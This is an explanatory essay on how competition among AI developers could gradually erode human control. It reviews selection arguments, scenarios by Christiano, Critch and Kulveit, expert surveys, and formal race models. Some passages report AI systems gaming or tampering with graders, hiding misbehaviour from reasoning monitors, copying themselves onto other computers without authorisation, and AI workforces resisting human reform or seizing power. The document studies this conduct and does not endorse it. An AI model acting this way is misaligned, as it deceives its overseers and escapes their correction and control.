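In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the main argument that competition will set off this kind of accumulation. He starts from the point that natural selection doesn't need genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three, because many developers will make different systems and build new versions from old ones, and customers will adopt some systems more widely than others.

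He then argues that the variants that spread will tend to be "selfish", by which he means only that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, and although it may rarely use them, it does better when breaking the law would help.

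Several of his examples closely match the conditions for compounding. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is part of a company's daily operations, the company is much more likely to switch off the first. Over time, systems that are hard to remove make up more of the population, and losses become more persistent. Oversight also declines over time. People check the outputs carefully at first, but after months without needing to correct anything, they stop checking for the sake of efficiency. A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year might start asking it for a new campaign without giving those instructions, which saves money but makes the company less able to notice mistakes.

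Hendrycks thinks rounds of selection should be counted in generations, not years. Several AI generations could fit into minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. But a new version counts as a round of selection only when something decides whether it spreads. As long as customers and managers make that decision, the pace depends on how quickly they can compare products. Selection could reach the much higher speeds only if AI systems evaluated and replaced one another without waiting for people.

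Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and later language models acquired abilities that their makers had not predicted. At each stage, performance rose while people understood less of what the system was doing. This history does show that AI lost a useful property, being understandable, because a more capable type of system lacked it. It is weaker evidence that small losses from competition add up, because the new methods could do things the old ones couldn't, and researchers would probably have switched to them even without rivals. One large switch also gives little evidence of whether each further round of competition will bring another loss.

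The argument makes selection among AI systems very plausible, but it does not establish that a harmful trait would have an advantage, or how large that advantage would be. If fines and lost customers cost more than the occasional crime brings in, the agent told not to get caught does worse than the law-abiding one, and selection favours good behaviour.

### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows, since dog breeding meets them too. They argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is a marginal case because engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, make large leaps instead of small random variations, and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. Most importantly, people choose what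 to copy, and they can choose docile and obedient systems even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich concede that if superintelligent AI systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, the danger to human societies would be grave.

Their reply is persuasive against the idea that competition by itself gives AI systems a drive to dominate. It does less to answer the worry about value erosion, because the companies breeding AI are competing too. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that companies may breed AI for engagement and that society may suffer, much as it did from cigarettes designed to be addictive. He attributes such harm to people's desire for profit, not to blind evolution. This distinction matters when deciding whom to blame, but a harmful trait that grows 2 percent faster per round takes over in 232 rounds whether a company selected it on purpose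 or nobody did.

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They think AI research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and that domestication offers false reassurance about controlling AI. Selecting cattle for milk and maize for size did not make either harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that has kept humans in control of everything else.

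Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill need not bring a wish to dominate, but a chess program can only move pieces, whereas companies give AI agents access to their code and accounts. Boudry has a better answer to Müller and colleagues, who worry that once anyone can copy and modify a model, many different users will shape which versions spread. He points out that thousands of separate breeders produced the dog breeds by selecting for different traits. Having many users select among models similarly makes it less likely that every AI system ends up with the same bad trait, though it would not stop a trait that most buyers reward.

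### Whether breeders can see what they select

Breeding protects value only if breeders can recognise the traits they want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. But breeders could tolerate discovering a hidden flaw late, because a flawed dog rarely endangers more than a household.

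The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in which deception makes sense, and that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds that developers repair bad behaviour by retraining. But models are also selected during training and testing, which can favour those that fool the evaluator. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. They also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Such behaviour weakens repair even if the models don't want anything.

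Lo and Zhao's model gives a rough idea of how accurately people must recognise helpful AI systems for selection to favour helping. A family of AI systems can devote everything to its own growth or spend part of its resources helping people. Occasionally a shared failure hits the whole family, and people prefer to restore the systems that helped them. Suppose helping reduces growth by 10 percent and failures occur in 2 percent of cycles. If AI systems depend entirely on people for recovery and people always recognise the helpful ones, selection favours families in which 20 percent of the systems help. If people are right less than about 86 percent of the time, selection favours no help at all. Even if people's judgement is perfect, help also disappears once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

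The outlook is much better if people also reward helpful systems in ordinary times, as customers do when they buy more of a good product. In the same model, when people judge correctly 95 percent of the time, a reward worth about 11 percent of normal growth is enough to make every system helpful. Domestication therefore works when the breeders reward helpfulness enough, judge it well enough, and keep doing both. Punishment is less dependable because, when evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can make evasion more advantageous than good behaviour.

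### If some systems escape the breeders

Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, by accident or because someone releases them. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit prompting, and that some have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They claim only that these abilities make evolution possible, not that evolution produced them. An imperfect attempt to eradicate such systems could then make the problem worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria alive.

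Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been spreading for decades, and defenders have repeatedly caught up, so repair has kept pace with loss in that case. He also points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, but parasites need their hosts. Lo and Zhao's model shows a similar effect of dependence. When AI systems can't recover from failures without people, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, so AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. This protection disappears once AI systems can grow on their own.

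By July 2026, both sides supported restrictions on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, and Boudry endorsed an outright ban. They still disagreed about how near the danger was. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, which would examine both the model and the whole system around it. For harmful traits that spread through ordinary competition, it would be especially useful to measure how much faster a product with the trait grows than one without it, and how long people take to find and remove the trait.

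## Scenarios of gradual loss and how likely experts think them

The formulas for compounding do not specify what people would lose in each round of an AI race or why they would not restore it. Several researchers have tried to explain this with scenarios in which each event leads to the next. If a scenario is coherent, its outcome could happen without an inexplicable step, and critics can identify which step to dispute, but they still cannot tell from its coherence how likely the outcome is.

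Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has seven steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of only about 21 percent. Christiano acknowledges this in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. But an ending can be much more likely than any particular route to it. Ten incompatible stories with a 3 percent chance each would make their shared ending 30 percent likely. Estimating the probability of an ending therefore requires judging the whole family of stories, and there is little data for an unprecedented risk. Kasirzadeh counts this lack of data among the main limits of quantitative estimates, and thinks that qualitative methods such as scenarios are most useful where data is scarce.

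### Optimising what is easy to measure

Half of Christiano's post describes a slow loss, which he calls "going out with a whimper". He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, because that requires understanding what Alice would do and why it would turn out well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap in how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

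People already rely on stand-ins for what they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives test scores for education and gross domestic product (GDP) for welfare as examples. A stand-in works as long as the easiest way to raise it is to improve the real thing. In Christiano's scenario, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually they score best by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Companies that once profited by serving customers come to profit by deceiving them and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do some good with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have done it.

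In this scenario, people lose the ability to steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. For a while they notice when a measure has gone wrong and replace it. As the system grows more complex, they leave repairs to AI, which again pursues something measurable. Eventually, millions of AI systems still pursuing their simple goals oppose large attempts at reform. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a simpler reason why people could not reverse the change. Once they have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other workforce, and the AI workforce could stop them from going back.

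Competition has a limited role in Christiano's scenario. He expects that some states might slow down, and that they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Competition therefore discourages slowing down, but even a world government without rivals could rely on a poor measure, such as judging its police by the number of complaints.

The argument is weakest in explaining why people who notice the trend would fail to stop it before it was too late. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found Christiano's post unclear on this point. Part of Christiano's answer is that the evidence would be ambiguous. People really would be getting richer for a while, and intellectuals could reasonably disagree about whether the purposes of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In the comments, Christiano added that the slow period might be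 brief. He suggested that if progress is so fast that machines have surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, hardly anyone will care what happened in 2048. He described the slow period because he thinks it contains people's last chances to change the outcome.

### Companies that trade with one another

Competition plays a much larger part in the "production web", a scenario the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The scenario begins with software that helps managers and soon does most of their job. Companies that let the software make decisions negotiate faster and close more deals, so their rivals adopt it too. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading mostly with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a network that needs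 nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain, and harm is hard to prove in a legal system that judges it by consumer welfare. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

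Critch tells three versions of the story to show that the ending depends little on the details. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plans than to divert one member.

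Christiano objected that the story leaves out the crucial decisions. Suppose each company's AI chief executive is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what the shareholders want. Competition explains why it would invest heavily, but not why it would spend the proceeds on things useless to them. If air were running short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure air as to build factories.

In Critch's reply, the board at first meets regularly with the AI chief executive to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, and antitrust law may stand in the way. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. A system that preserves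 99.99 percent of what matters at each step preserves practically nothing after a million steps.

That result depends on nobody repairing the losses. The story about the board is convincing on how owners lose oversight, but much less so on how they run out of air, because an AI that was still mostly loyal would have strong reason to warn them long before that.

### Automated war and an automated economy

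In the chapter on AI races in their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside tell one story about armies and one about companies. In the military story, officers first ask AI systems for advice, which turns out to be better than their own judgment. Then a new weapon makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Commanders fear they would have no time to respond, so they let AI systems control more and more of their retaliation. They know this is dangerous and would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One day a system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began.

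Each step leaves people a little less time to catch a mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had enough time to judge that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Automated systems can turn a small disturbance into a large one in much less time than he had. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms helped wipe a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. The market soon recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that escalated in the same way.

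Hendrycks and his co-authors use made-up numbers to explain why leaders might accept such a risk. If automating weapons brings a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and refraining brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war, leaders who see defeat as being as bad as extinction may choose to automate. Real leaders would rarely face such lopsided odds, but they might believe they did.

The economic story resembles Critch's, except that its main loss is human skill. People let AI handle their emails, then whole tasks, then whole departments. Business speeds up until people can't follow it, which gives them a reason to hand over more. With AI doing nearly everything, they have little incentive to learn, and eventually no one knows how to run things without it. Switching AI off also becomes harder because some people have grown attached to AI companions and want to give them rights.

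### How economy, culture and state weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues offer the most complete of these scenarios. They argue that people influence large institutions openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions can't function without human work. The second kind of influence is easy to miss because no one has ever seen a society without it.

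In the economy, companies that let AI decide outcompete companies that insist on close human oversight. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP in the United States, which gives consumers influence over the economy, but most people would lose much of this influence along with their wages. The change can begin before AI is ready, because workers and companies that expect automation invest less in training, which makes automation more attractive when it arrives.

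Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. This limit weakens once AI systems can create and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out the same character in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

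States need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Military and economic rivalry pushes states to automate the work of all three. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. This doesn't always happen, as Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Automated police and armies would make governments even less dependent on citizens than oil money does, because they would also remove the threat of mutiny and let governments stop protests before they grew.

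The argument also holds that people can lose further influence when they use one institution to repair another. If workers lose their wages and ask the state to support them from taxes on AI companies, they become dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If they ask it to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they see and hear. If they respond by giving voters more direct control over the state, manipulated voters can do more damage. Each remedy relies on an institution that is also under pressure, so people could end up with no dependable way to undo the loss.

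A country that refused to take part might preserve its citizens' influence, but the strongest economies would then be the ones whose citizens had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest checking whether it is happening by tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws.

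### Accumulation without a race

These scenarios can involve both decisive and accumulative risk, the two kinds Kasirzadeh distinguishes. The military scenario ends in a decisive event, but small concessions lead up to it. Her own scenario is set in 2040, in a world full of connected devices. Manipulation makes public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household appliances and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance spreads in democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. In her account, these smaller disruptions prepare the way for the final collapse.

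Her method comes from the study of systems such as electrical grids, where one failed power station can overload others. A disturbance spreads through connections, grows as other parts react to it, and may push the whole system past a point from which it can't return. Her diagram of the process zigzags to allow for partial recoveries.

Rivalry is only one of several causes in her scenario, alongside crime, misuse and ordinary carelessness. The scenario therefore supports the idea that losses can accumulate, but offers little evidence about whether competition produces them. An agreement to end the AI race would leave many of these problems in place.

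### Whether loyal AI would raise the alarm

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, made the most detailed case against gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. He first argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of the machines, who by default are people. AI systems can invest on their owners' behalf, so competition gives the owners no reason to hand over their property. Even if AI systems earned wages, the ease of copying them might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

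Davidson also questions whether the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would lose control. If engineers had solved alignment, these leaders could ask truthful, superhumanly capable AI advisers what was coming. There are only dozens of these leaders, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach and enforce agreements. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and take control of whatever those systems had won. He also expects culture to correct itself to some extent, since people who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish.

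One of the paper's authors replied that formal power may stop being real power. The British government does much in the King's name, but the King decides very little of it. Similarly, AI systems inside a ministry or company might serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. Leaders who put human control ahead of winning may also lose their positions to leaders who don't. As a precedent for ownership failing to protect a powerful group, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. When Wiblin raised the question of human ownership in an interview, David Duvenaud, another co-author, argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user doesn't prevent a race to the bottom.

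The aristocrats are a weaker precedent than they seem. They lost power to other people, so their case fits Davidson's view that power will become concentrated in fewer human hands. His economic argument is stronger, because the end of wages moves income from workers to owners, and moving it from owners to machines takes a further step. But this is little comfort to anyone who owns no capital. Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence through competition and cultural change, without any elite setting out to seize power. He therefore mainly disputes whether the erosion of value would reach everyone, and much of it could happen even if he is right.

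He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, would be working on alignment during the scenario. Nearly aligned systems would help to complete that work, while badly misaligned ones would sabotage it and probably seize power outright. Shulman made a similar point in 2019, in the discussion under *What failure looks like*. He expected people with fairly aligned AI to use it to reverse earlier losses, such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks, so that the world would end up at one extreme or the other.

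Near the end of his notes, Davidson tries to write a better version of the scenario and finds it more convincing than he expected. About 20 leading companies in several rival blocs develop AI, and hundreds of others adapt it for customers. Truthful AI is available, but many people prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks. They come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, partly because this belief excuses what they are already doing. People who want the truth tend to deploy less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. This selection among customers answers the argument about loyal advisers better than the comparison with the King does, because an adviser can warn only the people who choose to consult it.

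### What experts have estimated

In 2021, Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of expert views on several of these scenarios. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The options included the slow scenario from Christiano's post, AI systems that seek influence, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed widely, and most had little confidence in their own answers.

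We can't infer how likely a gradual catastrophe is from the survey results because of how the question was framed. A respondent who thought AI had a one in a thousand chance of ending civilisation could still have assigned half of that chance to the slow scenario. The survey also predates modern chatbots and most of the scenarios of gradual loss.

Forecasts vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who estimated in 2024 a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Christiano said in 2019 that his median outcome was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Davidson guesses that all humans being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.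 These figures are hard to compare because Critch counts every gradual path to extinction, including those with misaligned AI, while Davidson excludes misaligned AI but includes outcomes in which everyone survives.

Selection bias affects all of this evidence. People who think AI might destroy civilisation are more likely to take a job studying the danger, so the list of 135 probably left out people who find the idea silly. Asking respondents to assume a catastrophe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because many of them learned about the subject from the same few essays. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai warned that one vivid story can stick in readers' minds until it seems to be the main risk.

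The scenarios also depend heavily on questions outside AI research, such as whether voters would notice a loss of influence, whether governments would restrain profitable companies and whether rival states could keep an agreement. Political scientists, historians and economists have studied these questions much longer than AI researchers have, and a survey of AI safety and governance specialists captures little of what they know.

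## Models of a race decided by one choice of safety level

Expert judgements about a whole future are hard to check. A mathematical model covers much less, but its assumptions are explicit, so readers can work out what follows from them and what would change if one were false. In the simplest models of an AI race, each competitor decides once how careful to be, and then one of them wins.

The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its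 AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the probability that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/e without being undercut, which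 allows complete safety if its lead is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. The runner-up would have to choose a level just below 0.2 to beat it, which is worth about 0.2 to the runner-up. Standing aside is worth the same (0.5 × 0.4), so the runner-up has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with almost 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it would get by standing aside. At enmity 1, a leader with the same lead can choose a safety level of only 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 60 percent at enmity 0.5 and 80 percent at enmity 1.

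Armstrong and colleagues give this rule but explain it in only two sentences, and they leave out that the runner-up has to stay close behind, at safety 0.2 in the first example. If the runner-up were more careful than that, the leader could be too and still win.

Safety is a favourable case for this kind of model because a careless winner may lose its own prize, whereas a company that sacrifices its customers' privacy to get ahead can still enjoy the whole prize.

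### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk by treating each team's capability as a random number between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is high, teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners on safety rarely changes who wins. They compare three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. The table applies their formulas to six examples.

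| Teams, enmity, maximum capability | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, maximum 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
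| 5 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk, whatever the teams know, and neither does a higher maximum capability. When every team knows all the capabilities, adding teams always increases the risk, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because weak teams then take the biggest risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At enmity 0.5, five teams are safer than two once the maximum capability exceeds about 3.8.

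Ignorance is never worse than either kind of knowledge. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or merely spoil a victory it would have had anyway. The paper's abstract goes further, saying that danger increases the more teams know about one another, but this is too strong. In the table's first example, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. (Whether openness helps rivals who can react to what they see is a separate dispute, which requires models with more than one round.)

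Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That ignorance seems difficult to restore among companies whose products customers can compare.

### When the better team can lose

In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In the paper, a race is decisive if a small lead in performance (capability minus safety) makes victory very likely. A state with a performance lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5 and 99 percent when m is 50.

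The rule that safety equals the lead divided by enmity holds only in the limit as luck disappears. Under that rule, two evenly matched states would take no precautions. When luck also affects the race, they take some, because a state gains little by reducing safety if chance may decide the outcome anyway. Their safety level is then 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and m is larger when luck matters less. At enmity 0.5, safety is 0.08 when m is 50 and 0.8 when m is 5.

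Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if the race is decisive enough, but safer otherwise. In the example they plot, with enmity 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. Public knowledge is most dangerous when rivals discover that they are nearly level, and these rivals become more careful fastest when small advantages stop deciding the race.

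They illustrate the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented this race, but the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite revealed a close competitor and made the Americans hurry. These examples make the mechanism easy to understand, but they are weak evidence for it. There is only one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and the danger in the missile race came more from larger arsenals than from skimping on the safety of each missile.

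### Compute prices and safety subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what a government could achieve by changing the price of compute, the processing power AI developers need. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The effect of a higher price depends on three numbers: how strongly compute improves safety (α), how strongly it improves performance (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). When developers are identical, raising the price for everyone improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

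Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, they fall by about 16 percent, because the more powerful system is harder to control and the extra safety work doesn't make up for it. Expensive compute then helps by keeping everyone's systems smaller. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19 percent, so expensive compute does harm.

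A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing the race. This result assumes that the favoured developer values winning but gains nothing from finishing sooner once its rivals are beaten. A smaller subsidy can reduce overall safety if it goes to a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival, because the rival takes more risks to keep up. Subsidising the less cautious developer can even be better, since the advantage reduces its need to take risks and the more cautious one won't respond by taking many.

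Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model by computer for many combinations of numbers, so the results are patterns that haven't been proved. To use them, a government would also have to know θ for systems that don't exist yet.

### Splitting an industry into more firms

The number of competitors has a different effect when they share a limited supply of resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. In the model, when more firms split the same total, they put a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

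Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI is worse for them, on average, than not achieving it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. With few firms, it can also reduce the chance of disaster, but with many, it increases that chance.

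*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes them less reckless, provided that nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. A small advantage is less likely to beat many opponents than one, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others it kills. The two models differ partly because precautions in Polborn's use up no resources, so there is no fixed supply of resources to split.

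In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that each company races harder as the number of companies grows, if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may individually slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples. Whether mergers would make the AI race safer therefore depends on what happens to the merged companies' resources and how much danger each separate project adds.

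### If there is more than one winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn instead assumes that every competitor has a working product and that the least careful one determines the risk for everyone. A competitor who alone takes more care then gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so all competitors end up as reckless as the one who most wants to win.

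Competition can lead players to accept a very high risk of catastrophe. In one of Polborn's examples, two players value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and a player who is 10 percent more powerful wins about 95 percent of the time. Even in the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is about 42 percent.

A large lead may also stop making the race safer. Under the original rule it always does, because the leader can take more precautions and nobody else's matter. But a losing state may still use a dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard, unlike a bitter enemy, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

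Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a proposal for companies to promise to give away much of any enormous future profit from AI. Losing the race would then hurt a company less, which amounts to lower enmity. If the promise reduced enmity from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could double its safety level. Gan gets a similar effect from sharing research instead of money. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

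### If safety earns money

All the results so far, apart from some of those on compute, assume that precautions reduce speed or power. Jensen and colleagues also let θ be zero or negative, which means that precautions have no such effect or even help, as they might for self-driving cars that nobody will buy unless they are safe. Close rivals then keep their safety levels high, so the race to the bottom disappears. The advice on subsidies can also reverse, because helping the weaker developer keep up gives it less reason to cut corners.

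Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that build products on the same AI model and lose money when it gives bad advice or insults a customer. Competition generally makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The developer that supplies the underlying model may still spend too little, because other companies keep part of what its safety work is worth. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies to the frequent, visible failures that a business can learn to price. (The experience of other industries tests how often customers actually pay for safety.)

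### If the careless have to pay

Competitors in the model of Armstrong and colleagues lose the prize in a disaster but pay nothing for the harm they do to others. If a team whose AI causes a disaster must also pay damages worth half the prize, the same derivation shows that a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity 0.5 can choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4 and still win. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to accept safety just below 0.6, which is worth 0.6 minus a 40 percent chance of paying 0.5, or 0.4. Standing aside is worth 0.5 × 0.8, also 0.4. Moderate damages can therefore change the outcome a great deal, but only if companies expect that they could pay and that a court would still exist to make them. Neither is likely after the worst disasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out,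 delayed or hard to trace to their source.

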